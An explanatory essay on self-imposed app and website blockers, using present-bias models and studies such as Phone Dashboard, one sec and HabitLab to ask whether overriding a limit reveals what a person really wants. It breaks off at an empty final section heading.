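# Self-imposed blocking tools and the gap between reflective and revealed preferences

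## What a choice shows and what a blocker adds

A blocker is software that limits, delays or hides an app, a website or a feed. It usually restrains the person who installed it. Phones come with simple versions built in. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of 367 tools for digital self-control. About 60% of those on Google's app store blocked apps, and about half of those for Chrome hid or toned down distracting features such as the Facebook newsfeed. People who install such tools often still use the feeds.

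Economists and philosophers studied this kind of behaviour for decades before online feeds existed, mostly using cigarettes, desserts and alarm clocks as examples. It is now a practical matter for software too. Recommender systems rely on *preference learning*, which means inferring what people want from data about their behaviour or judgements, usually to train or steer a system. AI assistants take instructions that the same user may contradict a few hours later. In both cases, someone has to decide what a person's behaviour shows about what they want.

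A person might scroll through a video feed for two hours every night but also install a blocker to close it at ten, then tap past the blocker most nights. They freely chose both, so the scrolling is evidence that they want the feed and the blocker is evidence that they want to be without it. It is not obvious which evidence to believe.

A person's *revealed preference* is what they appear to want, judging only by their choices. Someone who scrolls for two hours a night instead of sleeping reveals a preference for the feed over sleep. Their *stated preference* is what they say they want, such as when they say in a survey that they would like to scroll less. Their *reflective preference* is what they endorse when they consider the matter calmly and with the relevant information. A stated preference may not be a reflective one, because people shade their answers towards what sounds respectable.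 For example, around 30% of American nonvoters told researchers that they had voted, according to studies from 1964 to 1980 cited in *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the economics of self-binding.

### Why a blocker is awkward for revealed preference

Economists prefer to infer what people want from their choices, partly because what people say they want is unreliable. An observer cannot see a desire, and people can claim to want something without giving anything up, whereas choosing one thing means giving up another. The observer also does not have to judge whether the want is a good one.

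Installing a blocker is a choice, but it fits the revealed-preference method poorly because it removes an option that the person would otherwise take. Standard theory gives no reason to do this. If someone prefers A to B, having both on offer is exactly as good as having A alone, since they will pick A anyway. Someone who prefers sleep to the feed therefore gains nothing by blocking it, while someone who prefers the feed is worse off. Bryan and colleagues point out that a standard chooser might be indifferent to such a restriction, but would turn it down given even slight uncertainty about the future.

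Economists use the term *commitment device* for this kind of arrangement, which a person uses to make a later choice of their own harder, more expensive or impossible. Bryan and colleagues found the term surprisingly difficult to define from the arrangement alone, so they defined it partly by motive. The device's purpose must be to help the person carry out their own plan when they themselves are the likely cause of failure. Painting one's nails with bitter polish to stop biting them qualifies, but buying pink polish for next month probably doesn't, although it ties up money in much the same way. On this definition, a blocker that someone installs only to placate a spouse is not a commitment device, so an observer can't tell from the installation alone whether a blocker is one.

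Commitment devices differ in strength. A *soft commitment* is easy to override, while a *hard commitment* is difficult or impossible to override. Lukoff and colleagues give Apple's Screen Time, which shows a warning with an "Ignore Limit" button, as an example of a soft commitment, and the desktop program Freedom, which blocks websites with no override option, as an example of a hard one. An *override* is the act of dismissing, snoozing or removing one's own limit. The same action can be a *lapse*, in which the person gives in to temptation, or a *revision*, in which they change their mind for reasons they would stand by.

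A self-imposed block is one kind of *precommitment*, an instruction or limit that a person sets now to govern their own later behavior. A request to a friend or an AI assistant also counts, even if nothing enforces it.

### A model of the conflict

The usual explanation of why people make such arrangements is *present bias*: they give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, so that their plans and their later choices disagree. The standard formula goes back to Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak in 1968. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, a paper of 1997, used it to show why consumers might want to constrain their own future choices. Seen from today, the value of a course of action is

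U₀ = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is how good or bad things are now, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the same measure for later periods. The factor δ (delta) represents ordinary patience and reduces the weight of each further period by the same proportion. The factor β (beta) applies once to every later period, however far away it is. If β is 1, the person has no present bias, and a plan they make today still looks right tomorrow. If β is below 1, the person gives extra weight to the present, and each later period gets that extra weight when it arrives.

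Suppose an evening of scrolling gives 6 units of pleasure tonight and causes 8 units of harm tomorrow, in tiredness and lost work. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1, and let staying off the feed count as 0. At noon both the pleasure and the harm lie ahead, so β shrinks both, and scrolling is worth 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4. The person plans not to scroll. At night the pleasure is immediate and β shrinks only the harm, so scrolling is worth 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4, and the person scrolls. They have learned nothing new since noon, and neither the 6 nor the 8 has changed, so the choice changed only because the pleasure became immediate.

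With a pleasure of 6 and a β of 0.7, the plan and the later choice conflict only if tomorrow's cost is between 6 and about 8.6. At lower costs the person scrolls as planned, and at higher costs they go to bed as planned.

The value of 0.7 is illustrative and on the strong side. Laibson's 2018 lecture *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* lists estimates of 0.93 from an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger and 0.82 from one by Fedyk, both of which had people do tedious tasks. At 0.82, the range of conflict narrows to costs between 6 and about 7.3, and the person in the example would put the phone down. The temptation to check a feed may well be stronger than the temptation to put off a tedious task. Lukoff and colleagues cite a study in which people said they failed to resist the temptation to watch television or check social media 76% of the time,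 compared with about 30% for smoking or drinking. But self-reported failures can't be converted into a value of β, and measuring the effect in daily use requires field experiments on people's own phones.

Whether the person at noon wants a blocker depends on what they expect of themselves. A *sophisticated* person foresees their own present bias. They know that without a blocker they will scroll, which they value at −1.4 at noon, and that with a blocker that holds they will get 0. They would give up as much as 1.4 at noon to have the blocker, or as much as 2 if the loss comes tomorrow, since β shrinks that loss too. A *naive* person does not foresee the bias. They expect to follow the plan and get 0 either way, so they see a blocker as a needless nuisance.

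This is why economists became interested in commitment devices as evidence. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe how researchers treat them as "smoking guns", behaviour that no time-consistent preferences can explain. They add that only sophisticated people, who foresee their own self-control problems, would want a smaller set of choices. On this reading, the blocker shows that the person with the feed knows their wishes at noon and at night differ.

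O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people are partly sophisticated and partly naive about their β, and in the example a small misjudgement is enough to make a blocker fail. If the person believes their β will be 0.74 tonight, they expect scrolling to be worth 6 − 0.74 × 8 = 0.08, so they pick a soft blocker that takes 0.1 units of effort to dismiss. When night comes, scrolling is worth 0.4, and they dismiss the blocker. Bryan and colleagues call this under-committing, and note that firms can profit by selling partly naive people devices too weak to stop them. Someone who pays for such a blocker and then overrides it is worse off than if they had never bought it. A person who believes their β is 0.8 doesn't choose a blocker at all, because they expect to resist without help.

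There is some evidence that people underestimate their own present bias. In Fedyk's experiment, as Laibson reports it, participants put other people's β at 0.87, close to the measured 0.82, but their own at 1.03, which amounts to no present bias. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, 48 of 80 subjects chose to commit themselves, but subjects were generally unwilling to pay for it. Those who committed showed more present bias than the group as a whole (a β of 0.88 against 0.93), as one would expect if they had some idea of their problem. Choosing a free blocker is still weaker evidence than paying for one, because it may reflect either a firm wish to be rid of the feed or only a mild one.

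In 2001, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a rival model that explains the same behaviour by treating temptation itself as harmful. Bryan and colleagues discuss it alongside the β–δ model. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, an available feed can hurt even someone who resists it, because resisting takes effort, whereas in the β–δ model a feed left unopened does no harm. Suppose the person judges at noon that scrolling would leave them 1.4 worse off, and its pull at night is worth 1. They stay off the feed, but the effort leaves them 1 worse off, so they would pay up to 1 for a blocker. If the pull is stronger than 1.4, they give in, and a blocker is worth 1.4 to them, as in the β–δ model. The amount a habitual scroller will pay therefore cannot show which model is right. The difference still matters for interpretation, because in Gul and Pesendorfer's model both the noon choice and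 the night choice are correct for the circumstances in which the person makes them, which keeps revealed preference intact.

### Two selves, or two levels of desire

Economists often describe the noon person and the night person as separate players, an idea that owes much to Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on bargaining and military strategy. Schelling (1978) wrote in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* that people trying to quit a habit behave like two people, one who wants clean lungs and another who adores tobacco. The two selves are in conflict when one wants to control what happens during the other's turn. Ordinary changes of mood are different, because someone who wants quiet in the morning and company in the evening is content to let each mood have its turn. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) gave an example very close to a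 blocker. Knowing that he would want to watch the late movie, he would ask for a hotel room without a television, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The two selves are in a strategic game, but they can hardly negotiate, because one acts at noon and the other responds at night.

Schrage's 2026 working paper *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* applies this to AI agents. A finance chief tells an agent to flag any supplier renewal that raises the price by more than 5%, then at 11pm orders it to push one through anyway. The agent has to follow either the earlier instruction or the new order.

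The philosopher Harry Frankfurt placed both sides of the conflict within one person. In a 1971 paper, summarised on a teaching page at Pomona College, he separated first-order desires, such as the desire to take a drug, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. A "wanton" has cravings but does not care which of them wins. In later lectures, *I. Taking Ourselves Seriously II. Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) held that a desire a person has disowned may still overpower them but has no authority over them. On this account, the blocker could be a sign of a second-order desire, the person's wish that they didn't want the feed. An obvious objection, also raised on the teaching page, is that there could be a third or fourth level of desire, so it is unclear why the second should be decisive.

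The β–δ model does not settle that kind of question, because it explains why a person plans one thing and does another equally well whether the plan is wise or foolish. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, recalled that as a boy he went to bed with one blanket too few, to toughen himself for Antarctic exploration. He made that decision each evening while he was warm, then lay awake in the cold and cursed his earlier self for it. The person setting rules at noon is like the boy when he was still warm, since they do not yet have to get through the evening.

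Bryan and colleagues make a similar point about a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract to pay a friend $1000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. The contract helps her only if the penalty is large enough to keep her running and she was right beforehand that the run was worth the pain. She may have been wrong, because people remember pain poorly and the Rachel on the road may have the better information. Similarly, the person at noon may have forgotten what the feed does for them at eleven at night after a bad day. If the evening's scrolling is actually worth 9 and not 6, it outweighs its downside of 8, and a blocker that works does harm. Either way, an observer would see a blocker installed at noon and a feed open at night.

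Economists who want to judge which choice is better usually bring in a standard from outside the data. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour what they call the long-run perspective: what a person would wish now, if fully informed, about all their future behaviour. This drops β from the sum, makes scrolling worth 6 − 8 = −2, and comes close to what reflective preference means. But treating it as the correct standard is, in Bryan and colleagues' words, "just an assumption, and one that is difficult to test". Under a more cautious rule, a change is an improvement only if all of the person's selves prefer it. That rule gives no answer here, because the noon self wants the feed closed and the night self wants it open. Bryan and colleagues don't take a side, but they are sympathetic to combining choices with other evidence, such as psychological data. Here, that might mean asking the person the next morning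 whether the evening was worth it.

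## Phone Dashboard: people who set limits on their own apps

Between March and July 2020, about 2,000 American adults let Allcott, Gentzkow and Song record how long they spent in each app on their phones. Some received a blocker, some received money for using their phones less, and some received both. From the results, *Digital Addiction* (2021) estimates that self-control problems, meaning that people use more than they would have chosen for themselves in advance, cause 31% of social media use.

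### The experiment

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that gave no hint of the study's subject. Participants needed an Android phone and installed an app called Phone Dashboard on it. The app recorded every five seconds which other app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which people in pilot studies had found especially tempting. Before the treatments began, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on these six, out of 333 minutes of total phone use. Allcott and colleagues call this "social media use", although it includes all web browsing.

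A random 60% of participants could use Phone Dashboard to set a daily time limit for any app on their phone. It warned them five minutes and one minute before an app reached its limit, then closed the app. A new or changed limit took effect only the next day. In their preregistered analysis plan, *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2020) explain this delay with two selves much like Schelling's, where a "long-run self" can restrain a later "present self". Because people cannot change today's limits, the limits they set show only what they want for later days.

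The study randomly assigned people to five versions of the limits. One fifth could snooze a limit when they reached it and immediately get as many extra minutes as they asked for. Three other groups had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes before the extra time began, and the last fifth could not snooze at all. Anyone could also turn the limits off permanently, and about 4% did. For most people, the limits were stricter than those in Apple's Screen Time. The researchers left the comparison between delays for a separate paper, still forthcoming in June 2026, so the results below average over all five versions.

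Independently of the limits, a random 25% of participants received a bonus for using the six apps less. They earned $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over 20 days, or $2.50 for each hour they gave up. They learned of the bonus three weeks before it started, so the researchers could see whether they would cut down in preparation.

Participants also answered a survey every three weeks, in which they predicted their future phone use and said how much they would ideally have used their phones. They earned a small reward if their prediction came within 15 minutes a day of their actual use. Between surveys, the researchers texted them questions, including whether they would ideally have used the phone less in the past 24 hours.

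### How many people wanted limits

Participants did not have to set limits and earned nothing by doing so. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that 89% of the people who could set limits "chose to set binding limits". The 2021 paper defines this figure more exactly, as the share who had a binding limit at some point in the twelve weeks. In the final three weeks, at least three weeks after the last survey, 78% still had one. That is the better number for a claim that people want limits and keep wanting them.

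Both numbers use a generous definition of "binding". Limits counted as binding if they would have cut off any of a person's use in the three weeks before the treatments. A two-hour limit on Facebook, for example, is binding for someone who passed two hours on a single day of that period. Most of the limits were stricter than this minimum, since on average they would have removed 53 minutes a day if nobody had snoozed them.

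The take-up is still surprising given what the same people had said earlier. In the first survey, 42% said they used their phones the right amount, and 34% were not at all interested in setting limits. If 89% then set a binding limit, roughly three in ten must have done so despite being content with their overall use. Some of them may have wanted to use one app less and another more. The set-up probably mattered too. The researchers asked people what limits they would like on each of the six apps, then encouraged them to set those limits. They think the feature would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

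Few people seek out such a tool outside the experiment. Only 5% of the sample already used an app to limit their phone use, and the researchers excluded them. The results therefore describe people who had not installed a blocker on their own, a somewhat different group from the scroller in the earlier example.

Experiments with gym contracts show that people sometimes accept a commitment by mistake or to please a researcher. This is less likely to explain limits that people kept for weeks. The Phone Dashboard researchers also measured how much participants valued the limits. After three weeks with them, participants made a series of choices between keeping the feature for another three weeks and giving it up for a sum of money. On average they passed up $4.20 to keep it. About 58% would pass up some money, and 20% would pass up more than $10.

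Only about one participant in 500 received what they chose, so little real money was at stake. Still, most participants put a price on their commitment, unlike those in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues. The Phone Dashboard participants also knew what living with the limits was like, so their answers are better informed than a first decision to install a blocker.

The bonus provides a second way to put a dollar value on help with self-control. Before learning who would receive it, participants chose between the bonus and various fixed sums, and on average they valued it at $64. In the online appendix to *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song use people's own predictions to calculate that it would have been worth about $39 to someone who expected no trouble with self-control. The other $25 is what people would give up for the pressure to use their phones less. About a quarter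 of participants chose this as their reason, agreeing that they wanted the incentive even if it might mean a smaller payment.

These measures agree on average but only loosely for any one person. The correlation between the strictness of someone's limits and the price they put on having limits was 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlation between that price and the extra value they placed on the bonus was 0.12. A person's limits are therefore a poor guide to how much they would pay to keep them.

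### What happened to use

Access to the limits cut use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. The reduction was 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks and still 19 in the last week, so novelty cannot account for most of it. The limits as set would have cut use by 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because people snoozed the limits.

People shifted some of the time to other apps and devices. They spent about 12 more minutes a day in other apps on the phone, where they had been less likely to set limits, and by their own estimates about 4 more minutes a day on the same six services on other devices. That leaves a net fall of perhaps 6 minutes a day. The limits worked fairly well for people who wanted to use Facebook less, but did little for people who wanted less screen time overall.

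In early experiments by Jordan Etkin and colleagues, which Medical Xpress described in *Want to spend less time online?* (2021), people with optional time limits spent more time online than people who had set none. Most Phone Dashboard users, by contrast, could not keep using an app immediately after reaching its limit, which may partly explain why their use fell.

A bonus for using the six apps less had a larger effect. While it was on offer, people who could earn it used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day (39%), so they valued more than a third of their use at less than $2.50 an hour. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 fewer minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 fewer over the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues interpret this as habit formation, meaning that using the apps less now makes a person want them less later.

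### From 22 minutes to 31%

The limits cut use by 16%, so the rest of the 31% has to come from a model. Its central term is *temptation*, written γ (gamma). Temptation is the extra value an hour on the apps seems to have when the time comes, compared with the value the person gave it in advance. If someone plans as though an hour of scrolling tomorrow is worth $1, but then acts as though it is worth $2, their temptation is $1 an hour. Temptation takes the place of β in the β–δ model.

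*Perceived temptation*, γ̃, is how strong the person expects the temptation to be. It is zero for someone fully naive and equal to γ for someone fully sophisticated. Habit enters as a stock of past use, which builds up as the person uses the apps and fades when they stop:

next stock = ρ × (present stock + present use)

Here ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that the stock fades more slowly. A further term, ζ (zeta), is the amount by which a larger stock raises the value of another hour on the apps. In the simplest version of the model, a person goes on using the apps until another minute no longer seems worth it, which gives

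use = (ξ + γ + ζ × stock − price) ÷ h

where ξ (xi) is the person's basic liking for the apps and h is how fast the value of another hour falls as daily use rises. (The paper uses η, which is −h.) The apps are free, so the price is normally zero.

The value of h comes from the bonus. Paying people $2.50 for each hour they give up works like charging them $2.50 for each hour they use. The bonus cut use by 55.9 minutes (0.93 hours) a day, so h is 2.50 ÷ 0.93, or about 2.68. Each extra dollar per hour cuts daily use by about 22 minutes.

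In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes (0.405 hours) a day. A price of $1.09 an hour (2.68 × 0.405) would have had the same effect. That price equals γ, the value of temptation, if the limits brought people down to exactly the amount they would have chosen in advance.

**The predictions give an estimate of γ̃, the perceived temptation.** People with neither limits nor a bonus used the apps for 6.1 minutes a day more than they had just predicted. By the same conversion, they failed to foresee about $0.27 an hour of the temptation, which puts γ̃ at about $0.82 an hour. On average, they foresaw three quarters of the temptation. The prices people put on the limits and the bonus imply higher values of γ̃, at $1.13 and $1.34 an hour.

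ρ and ζ can be calculated from how the bonus effect faded, from 55.9 minutes to 19.2 and then to 12.3. The ratio of the last two numbers reflects both the fading of the old stock and the further effect of lower use in between. Subtracting the ratio of the first two leaves only the fading, so ρ is 12.3/19.2 − 19.2/55.9, or about 0.30. The size of the remaining effect then gives a ζ of 3.08. Someone who uses the apps for an extra minute a day over three weeks will use them for about a third of a minute a day more over the next three.

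If a person's routine stays the same for long enough, the habit stock settles at ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), or about 0.43, times their use. Each daily hour then raises the value of another hour by 3.08 × 0.43, or about $1.31, which offsets nearly half of the $2.68 by which the value would otherwise fall. Removing $1.09 of temptation therefore reduces daily use by 1.09 ÷ (2.68 − 1.31), or about 0.8 hours. This is 48 minutes, or 31% of the original 153 minutes.

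About half of the 31% is the fall in use that the researchers saw when people first got limits, and the other half is the model's allowance for habit. The second half has weaker support. If lower use weakens the habit, the effect of the limits should have grown over the weeks, but it shrank from 24 minutes to 19. Allcott and colleagues note this tension and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

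The simplest version also assumes that people ignore their future habits when they decide how much to use. Participants predicted quite accurately that the bonus would have a lasting effect, but before it began they cut their use by only about 12% as much as a fully forward-looking person would have. Economists call this kind of inattention projection bias. Allowing for partial attention raises the estimate only from 48 minutes to about 50.

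A much more important assumption is that the limits removed all temptation. People often overrode their limits, and the assumption in effect treats every override as a revision and all remaining use as what they would have chosen in advance. But in surveys, people with limits still said they would ideally have used their phones about 9.5% less, compared with 15% for people without limits. From these answers, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the limits removed only about 38% of the temptation, which would mean that many of the overrides were lapses.

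Using this 38%, they estimate excess use at 123 minutes a day (four fifths of all use) when they infer temptation from the fall in use, and 43 minutes (a little over a quarter) when they infer it from the price people put on the limits. Most of their other estimates are between 47 and 71 minutes, and the confidence interval for the main one is 34 to 75 minutes. The 31% is far from precise, and it is towards the low end of their estimates.

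### Who overuses, and by how much

The excess varies widely around the average of 48 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues put it at under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. (The figure for the first group is 26% in the 2021 paper.) The researchers inferred each person's excess from how strict that person's own limits were, so someone who scrolls far more than they intend but doesn't realize it, and therefore sets no limit, looks the same as someone with no problem. Some of the 22% may be unaware of their overuse.

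The participants were younger, better educated and more likely to be women than American adults overall, with an average age of 34. Reweighting the sample to better match the population raises the estimate from 48 minutes to 52. But weighting by age or income can't correct for whatever made these people click on an advertisement and join a study.

The apps have also changed. TikTok was not among the six, and short-video feeds have spread across the platforms since 2020. If these feeds are more tempting than the apps in the study, the share would be higher today, but the experiment didn't measure that. The study also took place early in the pandemic, which 88% of participants said had increased their phone use. However, they reported having had similar attitudes to their phone use in 2019, and the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable as the pandemic went on.

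### Whether the excess is a mistake

The 31% measures the gap between what people plan and what they do, which is an error only if the plan is the right standard. The model assumes it is, as the long-run perspective does. It counts the value people put on an hour beforehand as real and the extra $1.09 as temptation.

By this standard, the harm from going over the planned amount rises from almost nothing in the first excess minutes to $1.09 an hour in the last. It averages about 55 cents an hour over the 24 excess minutes, a loss of 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that people passed up to keep the limits, which gives the model some support.

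If instead the value people put on the apps in the moment is the real one, a limit that removes those 24 minutes costs them 22 cents a day in lost enjoyment. Usage data alone cannot show which valuation is right. Any case for the plan has to come from what people said afterwards and what they paid once they knew the limits.

Those answers mostly favour the plan. People with limits less often reported using their phones longer than they intended or losing sleep because of them. They also rated the phone's effect on their lives 0.33 points higher on an 11-point scale. The bonus did not clearly raise that rating, even though it cut use by more than twice as much. Allcott and colleagues suggest this may be because limits make people feel more in control of their screen time. Both treatments improved an overall index of addiction and well-being two to three times as much for people who had most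 wanted to restrict their use at the start as for the rest.

The effects on well-being were small. The bonus raised a combined measure by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical difference between people). The limits raised it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from no effect. The gains were mostly in concentration and freedom from distraction. Neither treatment clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The surveys covered at most six weeks of reduced use, so the researchers don't know whether people would eventually find more peace of mind or regret losing contact with friends and family. The habit could also be partly beneficial if it forms because people learn to get more out of the apps.

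A person can overuse an app by their own standard and still be much better off with it than without it. Across 254 million American users, the $4.62 comes to about $20 billion a year. Allcott and colleagues compare this with estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay for it. A half-hour limit on Instagram is evidence that someone wants to use it less than they do now, but it may equally be evidence that they want to keep using it for that half hour.

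In their 2026 brief for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution, the researchers use these results to suggest what governments could do. Lawmakers could require platforms and phone makers to offer better limits, prompt people to set them, or even start everyone with a default limit that they can change. The evidence for prompting is the 89% take-up, which overstates how many people kept their limits. The case for defaults is weaker, because participants chose their own limits. Someone who leaves a default in place may want it, or may never have looked at the setting.

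The brief also discusses bans on particular design features, such as algorithmic feeds for children. The researchers distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance to be without it. It is merely engaging if they would gladly allow themselves more of it in future. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a platform cannot tell them apart by that measure alone.

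## One sec and HabitLab: blockers that the user can dismiss

The phone app one sec is much gentler than the limits in Phone Dashboard. Users choose the apps they want to open less often, and whenever they tap one of those apps, one sec covers the screen with a message and a short animation, usually a six-second breathing exercise. Two buttons then appear, one to continue to the app and one to turn back, so an override takes a few seconds and a tap.

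*Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users turned back from 36% of their attempts to open an app, and by the end they made 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. If they went through with 64% of the 63 attempts that remained for every 100 in the first week, they opened the apps about 40 times. That would be a fall of 60%, close to the 57% that the paper reports. The difference probably arises because 36% is an average over the whole period. A fall of 57% leaves 43 openings out of 63 attempts, so by the end users were turning back only about 32% of the time.

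The 57% figure is an imperfect measure of one sec's effect. It is calculated as if every attempt in the first week would have led to an opening without the pause. The field study had no comparison group, and people may well install a blocker when their use is at its worst, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway. The figure also measures openings rather than time spent, though one sec's website advertises a 57% reduction in "app usage". Riedel developed the app, and the website lists Grüning as its lead scientist, so two of the paper's three authors have a stake in the result.

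### Reflection or dislike of waiting

People who turn back at the pause may have reconsidered opening the app, or they may just dislike waiting. Grüning and colleagues tested the parts of the pause separately in an online experiment in which 500 people could watch real viral videos. The option to turn back reduced viewing the most, the delay reduced it less, and the message prompting people to deliberate had no effect.

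That result counts against the message, but people can reflect without a message telling them to. The order of events in one sec is more informative, because the button to turn back appears only after the animation, when the user has already waited. Carrying on and turning back then take one tap each, so impatience is no reason to prefer turning back.

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) makes this point about its own trial, which used an adapted version of one sec. The authority recorded the social media use of 269 teenagers for two weeks, then randomly assigned them to one of three prompts for four weeks. The waiting group had to wait six seconds each time they opened a social media app. The planning group did not have to wait, but had to say how many minutes they intended to stay. The reflection group had to say why they were opening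 the app and how they felt, but only every fifth time. All three groups could decide at the prompt not to open the app.

The waiting group turned back 27.6% of the time and the planning group 22.6%, so most of the turning back doesn't seem to require a wait. The reflection group turned back 13.8% of the time and hardly changed its overall use, but this may be due to how rarely the prompts appeared or to what they said.

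Daily time on social media fell by 36% in the waiting group and 31% in the planning group. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the same trial, puts the reductions at 38.0% and 33.8%. The trial had no untreated group, but the reflection group serves as a rough substitute. Its use barely changed, so the season or being in a study can't explain much of the fall in the other groups. Riedel and Grüning collaborated on this trial too, although a public authority ran the analysis.

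Dislike of waiting better explains the attempts that people stopped making. The teenagers had been opening social media about 50 times a day, so a six-second wait each time would mean watching an animation for five minutes a day. The waiting group cut its visits by 59%, and the average visit became 40% longer. Someone who wanted the feed as much as ever but hated the delay would do much the same, combining several short visits into one long one. But total time also fell by more than a third, which combining visits would not explain, so some visits were apparently not worth a six-second wait.

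The β–δ model can explain why people plan one thing at noon and do another at night, but it can't easily explain why they tap on an app and decline it after a six-second wait. For the person in the earlier example, scrolling is worth 0.4 when they tap on the feed at night. Six seconds later, the pleasure is still immediate and the harm still comes tomorrow, so scrolling is still worth 0.4 and the model predicts that they will carry on.

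A likely explanation is that the first tap was a habit rather than a choice. The Danish authority describes habitual use as an unconscious response to cues in the surroundings. If the taps were habitual, up to a third of one sec users' taps were poor evidence that they wanted the app, since they declined to open it when asked to confirm. Some users may also have declined because they felt they should. But most of the Danish teenagers called the experience of the prompts positive afterwards (71% in the planning group and 56% in the waiting group), and few called it negative (5% and 10%).

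### What happens over months

*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024), which Riedel also co-authored, covers a longer period. It uses past records from 1,039 existing users, who had used one sec for an average of 13.4 weeks and together made 1.3 million attempts to open an app. Users turned back from 33% of attempts. Over time they made fewer attempts, but they more often continued to the app after the pause.

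This could mean that the pause was wearing off. One user wrote that after a couple of months the wait had become just something to get through and stopped them less. Another reported that they now usually had an objective when they tapped on an app, so they carried on. Haliburton and colleagues favour the second explanation and conclude that use became more intentional.

The second explanation works even if nobody's resolve changes. Suppose someone starts with 10 habitual taps a day and 10 deliberate ones, and turns back from 60% of the habitual taps and 10% of the deliberate ones. They turn back from 7 taps out of 20, or 35%. If the habitual taps later drop to 3 a day and the person turns back from each kind at the same rate as before, the overall share falls to about 22%.

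The number of completed openings helps to tell the explanations apart, because it should rise if the pause is simply wearing off. In the six-week study it seems to have fallen, from roughly 64 per 100 first-week attempts (assuming users turned back at the average rate) to 43. The evidence for later months is weaker because few users contributed long records and the data include no one who had already deleted the app, so people for whom the pause stopped working may be missing.

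More than a quarter of the users (26.9%) took at least one break, defined as a period of over two days in which one sec recorded no attempt. Breaks typically lasted about two days, and were most likely to begin on a Friday and end on a Sunday. Attempts rose sharply just before a break, which Haliburton and colleagues took as a sign that people switched the pause off impulsively. Part of that rise comes from how breaks are defined. Each one starts straight after an attempt, so the hour before it always contains at least one. The weekly pattern seems more deliberate, since someone who suspends a limit every Friday and restores it every Sunday may just want a different rule at weekends.

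### HabitLab and the next visit

HabitLab is a browser extension that lets people loosen the blocker itself. Users choose which websites they want to spend less time on and how strongly HabitLab should intervene. An easy intervention might show a timer at the top of the page, a medium one hide the newsfeed until the user asks for it, and a hard one close the tab after a countdown. The harder settings work better. The median Facebook visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention, 185 with an easy one and 135 with a hard one.

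In *Not Now, Ask Later*, Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021) tracked how much intervention HabitLab users chose over time. Of the 8,372 users who picked a level when they installed it, most wanted some intervention, and "no intervention" was the least popular answer. HabitLab asked again on later visits, and among the 1,240 users who answered at least 200 times, 73% chose no intervention by the 200th answer. These users had kept HabitLab installed and kept visiting the sites they had wanted to avoid, so they are not typical of everyone who tried it.

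In a further study with 644 users, each time HabitLab asked users to choose a level, it also asked whether to ask again on the next visit or in the next hour, day or week. The most common combination was to choose no intervention and to be asked again on the next visit. Users who no longer wanted HabitLab to intervene should have picked the longest interval to avoid the question. If they wanted a different level each time, they should have changed level often, but users who had settled into choosing no intervention rarely did.

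Present bias can produce this pattern. Suppose an intervention causes 2 units of annoyance immediately and saves time worth 2.5 units later, and β is again 0.7. On the current visit, the intervention is worth 0.7 × 2.5 − 2 = −0.25, so the user declines it. If it is put off until the next visit, the annoyance and the benefit are both in the future, so the intervention is worth 0.7 × (2.5 − 2) = 0.35. A naive user therefore asks HabitLab to try again next time, expecting to accept. When the next visit comes, the annoyance is immediate, so they decline again.

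Kovacs and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that people may want to avoid feeling that they have given up. They also consider that users might value the question as a reminder, though visits were no shorter when it appeared and many users complained about it. A more mundane possibility is that users keep the option open because answering takes little time. The median answer took 1.55 seconds, a delay that someone only slightly unsure about the next visit could reasonably accept. But the option was of little use to users. Even when HabitLab asked no more than once a week, assuming that a user would repeat their last answer would have been right 92.8% of the time.

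People may also have moved towards choosing no intervention for other reasons. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that some people installed HabitLab to get through a deadline and cared less once it had passed, and that interventions lose their effect with repetition. Either would be a sensible reason to turn HabitLab off, but wouldn't explain very well why people kept choosing to be asked again.

### Switching a blocker back on

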